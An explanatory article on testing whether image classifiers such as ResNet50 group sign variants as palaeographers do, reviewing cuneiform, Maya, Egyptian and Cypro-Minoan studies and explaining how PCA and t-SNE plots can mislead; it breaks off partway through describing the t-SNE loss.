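# Testing whether an image classifier groups visual variants as human experts do, and what t-SNE plots can show

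## What is being compared, and why is a plot used to compare it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as letters of an alphabet, species of bird or types of blood cell. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in this arithmetic until the outputs match labels supplied by people. Before producing an output, the network turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called its features. The rest of the computation treats pictures with similar features as alike.

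Palaeographers, who study old handwriting, sort examples of a sign into variants by how it is written, and judge some variants to be more alike than others. Researchers who train classifiers on such material often ask whether the network's features group the examples in the same way. They usually check by projecting the features onto a two-dimensional plot and inspecting it.

A class is a category in the training labels, such as one sign of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia. A variant is a visually distinct form within a class. Variants of the same class have the same training label, though specialists tell them apart.

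### From picture to features

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet50, a fifty-layer network that serves as an example here. Its input is a picture stored as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, so the total is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces a new grid of these totals, called a channel. Filters in the next layer take in all the channels and can respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Through the layers, the grids shrink from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows to 2,048. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole picture. The last layer computes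 one weighted sum of those numbers for each class, and a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

The channels respond to different features at different depths. In an earlier and shallower network, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) found that second-layer channels responded to corners and edges, third-layer channels to textures, fourth-layer channels to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to entire objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer channel responded to the grass behind the objects, so late features can describe the background as well as the objects.

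Researchers usually take the features from the layer just before the output, which in ResNet50 are 2,048 averages, because early layers mostly register local detail and the output has only one number per class. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) plotted features from different depths of a network. Features from near the start did not group clearly by broad category, but those from the second-to-last hidden layer did, and they also separated indoor from outdoor scenes, although no training label marked that distinction. Using the layer before the output is still a convention. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that for networks with the most common training objective, the raw class scores matched human judgements of similarity better than that layer did.

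### Two ways to measure closeness

Suppose a network computed only two features per image, and three images had the features A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). The Euclidean distance between two images is the straight-line distance, found by subtracting one image's features from the other's, squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root. The distance from A to B is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the distance from A to C is √(1² + 1²), about 1.41, so C is the nearest neighbour of A.

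Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. Multiply the lists number by number, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

For A and B this gives (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, because B is A doubled. For A and C it gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so B is now A's nearest neighbour. Both formulas also work for lists of 2,048 numbers, and the two measures can disagree there too, so a statement about "the most similar images" is incomplete unless it names the measure. Scaling every list to length 1 first removes the disagreement, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 cos(x, y) and both measures rank the neighbours identically.

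### Class, variant and likeness

A classifier can assign images to the right class without keeping the variants of that class apart in its features. It can also do so without placing the variants that a person finds alike closest together.

For example, a classifier might separate handwritten 7s from 1s. Some people write a plain 7, some add a small flag at the left end of the top bar, and some add a stroke across the stem. A specialist might consider the plain and flagged forms closely related and the crossed form the outlier. Here are three imaginary networks with two features per image.

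| Network | Plain 7 | Flagged 7 | Crossed 7 | Closest to the plain 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | both, at distance 0 |
| Misordering | (5, 0) | (5, 6) | (5, 1) | crossed, at distance 1 |
| Matching | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | (5, 6) | flagged, at distance 1 |

Suppose the last layer of each network uses the first feature as the score for "7" and its negative as the score for "1", and every 1 is at (−5, 0). Every 7 then scores 5 for "7" and −5 for "1", which softmax turns into a probability above 0.9999 for "7". Accuracy is therefore 100 per cent in every row of the table. Yet the merging network doesn't distinguish the variants at all, and the misordering network separates them but places the plain 7 next to the wrong one.

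The example is contrived because its last layer ignores the second feature. In real networks, features can also change without affecting the class scores, though this is less obvious. The last layer of ResNet50 computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 features, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without altering any score. Variants may or may not spread out along those directions.

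Variants of a sign do sometimes seem to spread out. *DeepScribe* (2023), which trained classifiers on cuneiform tablets in Elamite, a language of ancient Iran, reported that the sign UL appeared in two groups in a plot of the features. The groups differed in the opening wedge, which scribes could correctly write as either a vertical or a corner-shaped impression. This is evidence that the variants were kept apart, but it doesn't show whether an Elamite scholar would agree with the distances among the forms of UL.

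Similarity can also be judged at different scales. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes coarse judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, from fine-grained ones within a category, such as how similar two species of butterfly are. The palaeographer's question is fine-grained, so showing that a network agrees with people on coarse judgements does not answer it.

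### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Even a very accurate network can arrange its features in very different ways, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They start with a network in which each class has its own weight vector and the images of a class cluster around that vector. They then shuffle the vectors among the classes and move each cluster with its vector. Every image is still closest to its own class, but the classes have new neighbours. As the weight vectors grow longer, the original and shuffled networks both give the correct class a probability approaching 1, so their outputs become almost indistinguishable. In a simulation, the divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the two sets of features, which would be 1 if a linear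 transformation turned one into the other, never rose above 0.001.

Networks can also perform almost equally well but arrange the classes differently when nobody has designed them to. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two features per image so that the features could be plotted directly. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another, though the losses on test images were 1.18 and 1.19. The arrangement is not arbitrary, since trucks and automobiles were side by side in run after run, and in separate experiments on synthetic data wider networks learned more similar features. But you couldn't tell from accuracy alone which arrangement a given network had reached. Training labels give a network even less guidance on how to arrange variants, because they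 distinguish the classes but not the variants within them.

Comparisons with human judgements also suggest that a more accurate network does not necessarily judge similarity more as people do. Across a large collection of networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.099) between accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and agreement with people about which of three pictures is the odd one out. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) used a lower-level task, in which people decide which of two distorted image patches is closer to the original. Agreement with people rose with accuracy up to a modest level and then fell. A ResNet with 52.0 per cent accuracy scored 68.5 on agreement, while a more modern network with 66.3 per cent accuracy scored 67.2. The gap is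 small, but so is the range between an untrained network's score of 64.3 and the human ceiling of 73.9.

More recently, Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, kept the architecture and images fixed and changed only the labels. Networks trained on eight very broad classes agreed better with human judgements of similarity than networks trained on the usual 1,000. Learning to make finer distinctions can therefore move a network's features away from human judgement. All of this evidence concerns different objects or distorted patches, not variants of one sign, but it does show that we can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that it groups things as people do.

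### Why people draw a plot instead

Instead of using a plot, researchers could measure distances in the features to check whether examples of the same variant lie close together, but they would need variant labels. These usually don't exist, because the training labels identify only the class and researchers want to avoid sorting thousands of examples by hand.

A projection, meaning a two-dimensional layout of the features, lets researchers work in the opposite order. They draw one point per image, look for clusters, and ask a specialist what the images in each cluster have in common. They can also colour the points by what is already known, such as class or place of origin. Donahue and colleagues coloured such plots by category in 2013. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018), Webb, Lei and colleagues also replaced each point with its image. Their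 network had learned to separate two types of white blood cell with 95 per cent accuracy. The plot, made from 900 cells, showed several groups of similarly shaped cells, although the labels distinguished only the two types.

This is a good way to find things nobody thought to look for. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025; an "embedding" in the title is a projection) compares such plots to microscopes and telescopes, and defends them against critics who liken them to tea leaves. But it places them firmly in exploratory research, where a plot suggests a hypothesis that then needs a separate test. It also explains that people skip this test because they instantly see nearby points as similar things, and the impression is hard to shake even when it is wrong.

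The simplest projection is principal component analysis, or PCA, which dates from the early twentieth century. It finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and plots each image by its position along the two. The three 7s in the matching network above have the same first feature and differ only in the second, so the first principal component of those three points is the second feature. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. PCA can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so a gap between clusters in a PCA plot is a real gap in the features. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separate in one of the 2,046 directions it leaves out. For example, Mehta and Bonner derived four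 broad classes from a network's own features, but the classes overlapped when they plotted one of that network's layers on its first two components.

Most studies of variants use t-SNE instead, a method that gives up straight-line projection in order to keep neighbouring points together. From t-SNE plots of cuneiform signs, for example, Verwimp, Smidt and colleagues (2025), in *Signs of the Past, Patterns of the Present*, concluded that their network represents variations of a sign in a way "similar to human intuition". A conclusion of that kind rests on a chain of four statements, each offered as grounds for the next:

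1. The images of one class form separate clusters in the plot.
2. Therefore they form separate clusters in the features.
3. Therefore the clusters are variants.
4. Therefore the network has a human-like sense of likeness.

Each inference can fail on its own. A layout method may draw clusters that the features do not contain. Clusters that the features do contain may reflect the lighting of the photographs or the museum that holds the tablets. The last inference can fail even when the earlier ones hold, as it does for the misordering network. Its 7s form three clean clusters, one for each way of writing the numeral, and a specialist who examined each cluster separately would find no misplaced 7s. But the distances between the clusters are wrong, because the crossed 7s are next to the plain ones.

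## What have specialists concluded from such plots?

Verwimp and colleagues carried out nearly all the steps in that chain for a handful of cuneiform signs, and they described their tablets and photographs in enough detail for readers to check several of those steps.

The signs come from letters, contracts and other everyday documents of the Old Babylonian period, about 2000 to 1600 BCE. Scribes wrote these documents in Akkadian by pressing a reed stylus into wet clay, and the forms of the signs differed from city to city and sometimes within one text. The team trained and tested its classifier on 258 tablets from Nippur, Sippar and Dūr-Abiešuḫ, three cities in what is now southern Iraq. Dūr-Abiešuḫ was a fortress town for people from Nippur, and its exact site is still unknown. The team kept eight tablets from a fourth city, Marad, only for testing.

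Annotators outlined every sign by hand and recorded what it was. This gave 360 classes, of which the team used the 206 with at least 20 examples, covering 97.9 per cent of all the signs. The classifier, a ResNet50, took square crops around each outline as input. The crops often included parts of neighbouring signs, which the team left in because early trials suggested that they made the predictions more robust.

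Wedges in clay are legible mainly through their shadows, so the team photographed the tablets in a portable dome that lights them from many directions. Software then calculated which way the surface faced at each point. The team used this information to make twelve kinds of picture, some resembling ordinary photographs and others showing only the relief. The network behind the plots was trained on a relief rendering called SketchB. Networks trained on SketchB classified 82.3 per cent of test signs correctly, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best of the photograph-like pictures.

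### The clusters and the sign list

The team ran t-SNE on the 2,048 features from the layer before the output and published plots for five signs, with each point coloured by city. For three of the signs they described these forms in different parts of the plot:

| Sign | Forms in the plot |
|---|---|
| SZU, a hand with an upright wedge for the palm and horizontal wedges for the fingers | A big thumb and a large little finger, with a varying number of small fingers between; a big thumb and fingers of roughly equal size; forms in between, some of them slanted |
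| UD, the sun rising between two mountains, turned on its side | Two upright wedges; one upright wedge, with the two angled wedges of the sun written more or less cursively |
| BI | Two corner wedges on the right, with a varying number of small upright wedges inside the sign; two wedges on the right that point towards each other |

They then looked for these forms in René Labat's *Manuel d'épigraphie akkadienne*, one of the most thorough printed lists of Akkadian sign forms, and found similar ones for all three signs.

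The team made the remaining plot, of ANSZE and GIRI3 together, after the classifier failed to recognise one example of ANSZE and ranked GIRI3 highest instead. In the plot, ANSZE from Nippur was on the left and GIRI3 from Dūr-Abiešuḫ on the right. GIRI3 from Nippur lay in the middle, with many examples close to Nippur's ANSZE, and the few ANSZE from Dūr-Abiešuḫ formed a separate cluster at the edge of Nippur's GIRI3. The team guessed from this layout that the unrecognised sign came from Dūr-Abiešuḫ, then checked and found that it did. Labat's forms of the two signs also make the confusion plausible.

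These four plots led Verwimp and colleagues "to assume" that their network represents variations in a sign much as human intuition does, and doesn't group them by background or image noise. In their closing section, they write a little more firmly that the plots "indicated" that the network tells variations apart in a way "akin to human analysis".

Verwimp and colleagues use the word "variant" with two meanings. They introduce it for the different readings of one sign, such as NI, which can also be read LI2 or ZAL. When they discuss the plots, they use it for different ways of writing a sign, as this report does. Their claim that the plots show clear distinctions between variants makes sense only with the second meaning, since the plots do not mark the readings.

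### City and museum vary together

The Nippur tablets are in Jena, the Sippar tablets in Berlin, the Dūr-Abiešuḫ tablets at Cornell University and the Marad tablets in Brussels. Different people photographed them at different times, using versions of the dome with different camera resolutions. So when the UD signs from Nippur gather in one part of the plot, the reason could be how Nippur's scribes wrote the sign or how the tablets were photographed in Jena. Statisticians call such a difference in photography a confounder, because it varies together with the variant and can produce the same clusters. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Paleographic Artifacts at Scale*, named confounders as one of two major problems in dating cuneiform tablets by machine.

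Tablets from different cities differ in date as well as in how they were imaged. The dated Sippar tablets come mostly from around the reign of Hammurabi, and the Dūr-Abiešuḫ tablets are generally later than those from Nippur. None of the tablets has an excavation record, so specialists worked out where they came from by studying the handwriting and the people named in the texts. If they assigned a tablet to Nippur partly because of how its signs look, some of the link between sign form and city was already in the labels before anyone trained a network.

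But there is also good evidence that the clusters do not simply follow the photographs. The UD cluster with two upright wedges consists mostly of Nippur examples but includes some from Sippar, and a BI cluster dominated by Nippur also includes a few from Sippar. If the clusters simply followed the photographs, these signs should have stayed with the other Sippar examples. Similarly, in the plot of ANSZE and GIRI3, the ANSZE from Dūr-Abiešuḫ lie beside the GIRI3 from Nippur, even though they share a museum and a photographer with the GIRI3 from Dūr-Abiešuḫ. Verwimp and colleagues do not report how many Sippar examples lie in the Nippur clusters, or what share of these have the two upright wedges.

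The SketchB rendering contains no colour, so the colour of the clay cannot have produced the clusters. In a separate trial, turning photograph-like pictures grey did not change accuracy. But a relief rendering still shows cracks and rough clay, and its sharpness presumably depends on the camera. The two examples Verwimp and colleagues give of background a network should ignore are sharpness and the tablet's surface.

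The most persuasive evidence doesn't come from the plots. The team also trained a network on Nippur signs alone and then tested it on all three cities:

| Sign | Nippur | Dūr-Abiešuḫ | Sippar |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD | 92.5% | 22.2% | 14.1% |
| SZU | 75.0% | 47.9% | 56.7% |

UD loses 70 and 78 percentage points, while SZU loses 27 and 18, which suggests that unfamiliar photographs are not the whole problem. Sippar is also the harder city for UD but the easier one for SZU. A simple explanation is that a network trained mostly on UDs with two upright wedges will do badly in cities where scribes usually wrote one, whereas the forms of SZU are more alike across the cities. This reading calls for caution because the team does not give the number of examples behind each percentage, and a blurrier picture might affect some signs more than others. The results also come from a different network than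 the one in the plots, which was trained on all three cities.

Marad provides a further test because no signs from its museum were used in training. A network trained on the other three cities was 93.4 per cent as accurate on Marad as it was, on average, on those three. When the team trained on one city and tested on another, the corresponding figure was between 51.4 and 79.0 per cent. So a network with varied training seems able to identify signs from an unfamiliar collection, but these results don't show how it arranges the variants. It would be useful to know whether the Marad signs in the plots fell among signs of the same form from other museums, but Verwimp and colleagues do not discuss their positions.

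The team is also more cautious about the cities elsewhere in the paper. Historians expect Nippur and Dūr-Abiešuḫ to have had similar scribal traditions, yet the network trained on Nippur did better on Marad than on Dūr-Abiešuḫ. The team acknowledges that this could be an artefact of the type of data, the dates of the tablets or the sizes of the datasets. The same caution applies to clusters that match the cities.

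Verwimp and colleagues also do not say whether the plotted points are training or test images. The Marad points must be test images. For the other cities, 80 per cent of the examples of each sign went into training, so a plot of the full dataset would consist mostly of pictures the network was trained on. It is hard to tell which way this would bias the result. A network can learn accidental details of its training pictures, such as a crack or part of a neighbouring sign, and these could create clusters. But training also pulls pictures of one class together, which could blur the variants. Plotting only test images would not remove the problem completely, because the team divided the data by individual sign rather than by tablet, so a test sign could come from the same tablet, scribe and photograph as signs used in training.

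The clusters of UD and BI probably follow the wedges. Differences in imaging do not easily explain the Sippar signs in the Nippur clusters, and the difference in wedges would predict the collapse of UD outside Nippur. But this evidence is indirect. Nobody compared signs of the same form from different museums, or signs of different forms from the same museum. A larger collection would make such a comparison easier. *A Large-Scale Dataset of Annotated Cuneiform Sign Images for Digital Palaeography* (2026) contains 158,946 sign pictures from 9,276 objects in several major collections, although someone would have to sort them by form as well as by sign.

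The evidence that the clusters match human intuition is weaker. A match in Labat's list confirms that a form is real and that a specialist thought it worth recording, but it doesn't show which of the plotted examples belong to that form, or which two forms a specialist would call most alike. The team checked clusters against the list but did not report how many of Labat's forms had no cluster of their own. The authors also interpreted the clusters themselves, with the cities marked in colour, and discussed five of the 206 signs.

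Independent labels would have helped, though they have problems too. In *Stylistic classification of cuneiform signs using convolutional neural networks*, Yugay, Paliwal and colleagues used signs already labelled by style to train a network to distinguish the two main styles of the first millennium BCE. Its classifications matched the labels 83 per cent of the time, which gives other teams a figure to improve on. But Yugay and colleagues point out that experts often disagree about style, so a second expert might have agreed with the network on some of the remaining 17 per cent.

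### Other scripts, judged by eye

The Elamite tablets in *DeepScribe* vary much less in origin, since they all come from one archive, which archaeologists found at Persepolis in 1933. *DeepScribe* applies t-SNE to the classifier's output scores, one for each of 141 sign classes, instead of to the layer before. PCA first reduces the scores to 50 numbers. The plot includes both training and held-out images.

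Most of the resulting groups contain several signs, so they show similarities between classes more than variants within a class. The team identified eleven groups by eye and compared them with printed sign lists, which since 1848 have ordered signs by their first wedges, from left to right. Some signs that are neighbours in the lists were also grouped together in the plot, such as IGI and KI, which both begin with a corner wedge followed by an upright one. Other groups contained signs that the lists separate. One included NI, IR, KAL, RU, UN, SA and IB, which all have two stacked horizontal wedges joined to two or three upright ones, regardless of where in the sign these occur.

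The team concluded that the signs were clearly organised by graphic similarity, and suggested that such groupings could help in designing better lists for students. The suggestion may well be right, since the traditional order ignores most of a sign's shape. But the comparison is a very easy test of agreement with experts to pass, because the team could count a group that matched the list as agreement and one that didn't as an improvement on the list. Any tidy-looking plot would probably have passed. The team also warned that distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot may mean nothing, but then described one group as "close to group one" and others as connected.

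Can, Odobez and colleagues involved specialists more directly in their 2016 study, *Ancient Maya Writings as High-Dimensional Data*. They used a hand-designed formula, not a neural network, to describe each glyph by the directions of its strokes around a set of sample points, then plotted the descriptions with t-SNE. The data were 630 drawings of glyphs from ten classes, mostly from stone monuments, and 1,487 variants from a printed catalogue. The team could adjust how much of the glyph each description covered, from nearly all of it to small local parts.

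With the widest setting, the ten classes formed fairly distinct clusters. With narrower settings, glyphs from different classes mixed wherever they shared a detail such as hatching or parallel lines. The Maya specialists on the team preferred the widest setting, but they still wanted clearer borders, fewer outliers and fewer "intrusive" signs in the clusters. Both kinds of plot showed real likenesses between glyphs, at different scales, and the specialists chose the kind that suited their purpose. They could therefore hardly use it as independent evidence that the method groups glyphs as they do. In two of the classes, they also noticed that glyph shapes changed gradually across the cluster. They thought this might correspond to a change over time or between places, but did not check it against dates or sites.

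Konrad's *Hieroglyphs in a Multidimensional Space* almost entirely avoids the problem of multiple collections, because it studies one Egyptian hieroglyph, the owl sign G17, using selected examples from photographs of one man's tomb chamber and sarcophagus, those of Harhotep. Konrad reduced each example to a black-and-white grid of 88 by 88 pixels and used PCA to turn the 7,744 pixel values into 30 numbers, again without a neural network. The main direction of variation separated owls with a one-stroke body from those with a two-stroke body. The second mostly reflected how far the sign was tilted.

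Konrad then used two algorithms to look for clusters in the 30 numbers. The first, k-means, requires the number of clusters in advance. Six clusters gave the best silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters with distances to the nearest other cluster. But when he looked at the average owl in each cluster, two pairs seemed to be duplicates. He switched to a method that merges the closest examples step by step and cut the resulting tree at four clusters. One held the single-stroke owls, and the others held two-stroke owls that leaned left, had more detail or stood on a roughly level line. Konrad may have been right to overrule the score by eye, but the four types then cannot count as independent confirmation of what he sees. One of his reasons for using computers was that such judgements are subjective, because experts attend to different features of a sign and their statements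 about likeness are "hardly reproducible".

### Two attempts to measure agreement

The most thorough of these studies concerns Cypro-Minoan, an undeciphered script that survives on fewer than 300 objects from Bronze Age Cyprus and the Syrian coast. Scholars have traditionally divided it into three scripts, CM1, CM2 and CM3, partly because some signs seem to occur in only one of them. Critics reply that many of these signs are variants of signs found in the others, and that they look different because scribes wrote more angular forms on clay tablets than on other objects.

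In *Unsupervised deep learning supports reclassification of Bronze age cypriot writing system*, Corazza, Tamburini and colleagues analysed 2,899 drawings of signs from 213 inscriptions. They did not train their network on the list of signs because the list was in dispute. Instead, the network repeatedly sorted the drawings into groups and learned to predict the group of each one. It also learned to predict whether a sign was a divider, using the signs on either side of it. The team trained twenty copies of the network from different random starting points and joined their outputs into 2,560 features per drawing.

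In a three-dimensional t-SNE plot, signs from clay tablets lay mainly on the outside and signs from other objects in the core. Several well-established signs formed strands that ran from the core to the outside. But a single cluster often contained shapes that scholars regard as different signs, for example because the shapes occur in the same inscription. The clusters partly followed the style of writing on each kind of object, so treating each cluster as one sign would have been a mistake.

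Corazza and colleagues turned this into a test that uses the features and not the plot. For each sign, they averaged the features of its examples on tablets and, separately, on other objects. The difference between these averages is an arrow from the sign's ordinary form to its tablet form. They then averaged the arrows:

v = (1/N) × Σ [c(Tᵢ) − c(Oᵢ)]

Here N is the number of signs, c(Tᵢ) is the average for sign i on tablets, and c(Oᵢ) is its average on other objects. If tablets change all signs in a similar way, adding v to a sign's ordinary form should give its tablet form.

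The team tested the method on 32 signs that both sides in the dispute accept. For each sign, they calculated v from the other 31, added it to the sign's ordinary form, and checked which tablet sign was closest by cosine distance. The correct sign ranked first in 22 cases and in the top five in all 32. Random guessing among 64 candidates would average 0.5 correct answers out of 32. A version without information about neighbouring signs ranked the correct sign first in 21 cases, so that information added little to the first-place score.

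The team then tried 13 disputed pairs that team member Miguel Valério had earlier proposed to merge. The expected partner came first in 8, where chance would give 0.75. It also came first in 2 of three further cases of a slightly different kind. Corazza and colleagues give the combined result as 11 out of 16, or 68.75 per cent, and call this nearly identical to the 69 per cent for the accepted signs. However, the expected partner came first in only 10 of the 16, or 62.5 per cent. Reaching 11 requires counting a second place, and when second places are counted, the accepted signs score 81 per cent. The disputed pairs therefore did somewhat worse than the accepted ones, but still far better than chance, and the result still supports treating Cypro-Minoan as one script. The result concerns whether two shapes are forms of the same sign, which is a narrower question than how similar a specialist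 finds them.

The group first developed its method on the Cypriot Greek syllabary, whose signs are known, and then turned to the undeciphered script, as Corazza describes in *Computational methods applied to undeciphered scripts from the Aegean and Cyprus* (2023). Born, Monroe and colleagues followed the same plan for proto-Elamite, an undeciphered script from ancient Iran, in *Learning the Character Inventories of Undeciphered Scripts Using Unsupervised Deep Clustering* (2023). Specialists have a working list of about 1,500 proto-Elamite signs and suspect that many are variants of one another.

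For proto-Elamite, Born and colleagues relied on expert judgement. They used standardised drawings of the signs and clustered the features directly, without a plot. They compared a network that used only the shape of each sign with three that also used its context, and looked for signs that the first network and the working list kept separate but one of the other networks merged. The network that used only the immediate neighbours produced two mergers, neither of which matched any known similarity in use. The one that used the preceding signs produced six mergers that were more plausible, including one between the hatched and unhatched forms of a sign that scholars read as "nanny goat". The third produced 17, many of them between signs that the list already marked as possible variants. Agreement with the experts' suspicions is encouraging, but the script is undeciphered, so there is no way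 yet to check whether the experts were right.

On scripts with known characters, the team could score the clusters using the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two requirements: each cluster should contain only one character, and all examples of a character should be in one cluster. On Cypriot Greek, the best of the new networks scored 0.76, and the network from Corazza's group scored 0.75. Scores were above 0.91 on a Japanese text in two printed fonts, but below 0.7 on English handwritten letters and digits with 55 versions of each, even though English has far fewer characters. Born and colleagues concluded that variation within a character is a bigger problem for clustering than a large number of characters.

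That makes the English result the most relevant one for variants, but the V-measure penalises the separation that a palaeographer sorting variants would want. A network that put plain and crossed 7s into two clusters would score lower because it split the examples of one character.

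## How does t-SNE turn features into a picture?

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives every image a position in the plane and then moves the positions around until images with similar features lie near one another. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton introduced it as an improvement on an older method, SNE. One of their plots shows 6,000 handwritten digits, described by their pixels and not by a network's features. The crossed 7s formed a small cluster of their own, although the method uses no labels. So t-SNE can bring out a variant that nobody marked. How much else the plot reveals about that variant depends on what the method keeps and discards at each step.

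### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

Researchers often begin by shortening the features with PCA, to 30 numbers per image in van der Maaten and Hinton's experiments. t-SNE then turns the distances between images into probabilities. It centres a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of the normal distribution, on each image i and computes

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

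Here xᵢ stands for the features of image i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the Euclidean distance between the features of images i and j, and σᵢ is the width of the curve. The sum runs over all images except i, so the probabilities for image i add up to 1. p(j|i) is the chance of drawing image j if a neighbour for image i is picked at random, favouring close images in this way.

Suppose there are only three other images, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the width is 1. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

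Perplexity measures how many neighbours such a set of probabilities effectively contains. It is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy in bits. If k images were equally likely, the perplexity would be exactly k. In the example H is about 0.79 and the perplexity about 1.7, so the image has a little under two effective neighbours. A wider curve evens out the probabilities:

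| Width | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 |

The user chooses the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and for each image t-SNE searches for the width that produces it. For a perplexity of 2, the image in the example would get a width of about 1.16.

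This search removes differences in density. Had the distances been 2, 4 and 6, a width twice as large would have given the same probabilities. Every later step can therefore treat a variant that scribes wrote almost identically every time the same as one they wrote loosely, as long as the pattern of distances within each is the same up to scale. The area a separate group takes up in the plot then depends on how many images it has and how they are linked, not on how much they vary. Adding a constant to every squared distance also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to prove that strongly and barely separated groups can produce the same plot.

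Perplexity matters most for rare variants. If a sign has only 15 examples of one form, each has at most 14 neighbours of that form. At a perplexity of 30, the curve has to widen until it includes examples of other forms. A low perplexity avoids this but gives less weight to larger groupings. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that raising the perplexity to 1 per cent of the number of points pulled related clusters together but lost some fine detail.

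The probabilities are not symmetrical. Put the four images of the example on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and give them all a width of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Seen from position 0, the image at 1 has a probability of 0.81. Seen from position 1, the image at 0 has a probability of only 0.45, because the image at 2 is just as close. t-SNE combines the two into a single affinity for the pair:

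pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

With n = 4 images, this gives (0.81 + 0.45) / 8, or about 0.16. The affinities of all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 1. Averaging the two probabilities also ensures that the position of an outlier, an image far from all the others, still matters in the plot. The probabilities from the other images to the outlier are tiny, but those from the outlier to the other images still add up to 1.

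### The crowding problem

t-SNE also needs affinities for the positions in the plot, which it can compare with those from the features. SNE used a Gaussian for both, and its plots tended to bunch up in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton traced this to a shortage of space, which they named the crowding problem.

Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. So if images are spread evenly around a given image in ten dimensions, there are 1,023 times as many between distances 1 and 2 as within distance 1, but the matching ring in the plane has only three times the area of the inner circle. If the plot shows the closest images at the right distance, it has to place most of the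 moderately distant ones much too far out. In SNE, a weak force pulled each of these misplaced points towards the centre, and together these forces were strong enough to close the gaps between groups.

t-SNE replaces the Gaussian in the plane with a curve that falls off much more slowly, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σ wₖₗ, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Here yᵢ is the position of image i in the plot, and the sum covers all pairs. The curve is heavy-tailed, meaning that it gives distant points more weight than a Gaussian does.

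In the earlier example, feature distances of 1, 2 and 3 gave exponentials of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Ignoring the sums that scale everything to 1, w takes these values at plot distances of about 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4, so the longest distance is now nearly twelve times the shortest. A Gaussian in the plane would have kept the proportions at 1, 2 and 3. The heavy tail lets moderately distant images move far away without being pulled back, which opens gaps between groups. Some of the white space in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the choice of curve, and a wide gap in the plot may correspond to a modest one in the features.

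### What the loss penalises

t-SNE looks for positions that make the q values match the p values as closely as possible. Its measure of mismatch, or loss, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises placing neighbours far apart much more than placing unrelated images close together. Suppose there are only two pairs of images. If both pairs have an affinity of 0.5 in the features but 0.999 and 0.001 in the plot, one pair of neighbours is now far apart, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 2.76. If the affinities are instead 0.999 and 0.001 in the features and 0.5 for both pairs in the plot, two unrelated images lie as close together as two neighbours, and the loss is 0.69. In more extreme versions, the first loss grows without limit, but the second never exceeds log 2, which is also about 0.69. Even this smaller penalty is indirect, because the q values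 must add up to 1, so giving more affinity to an unrelated pair leaves less for a real one.

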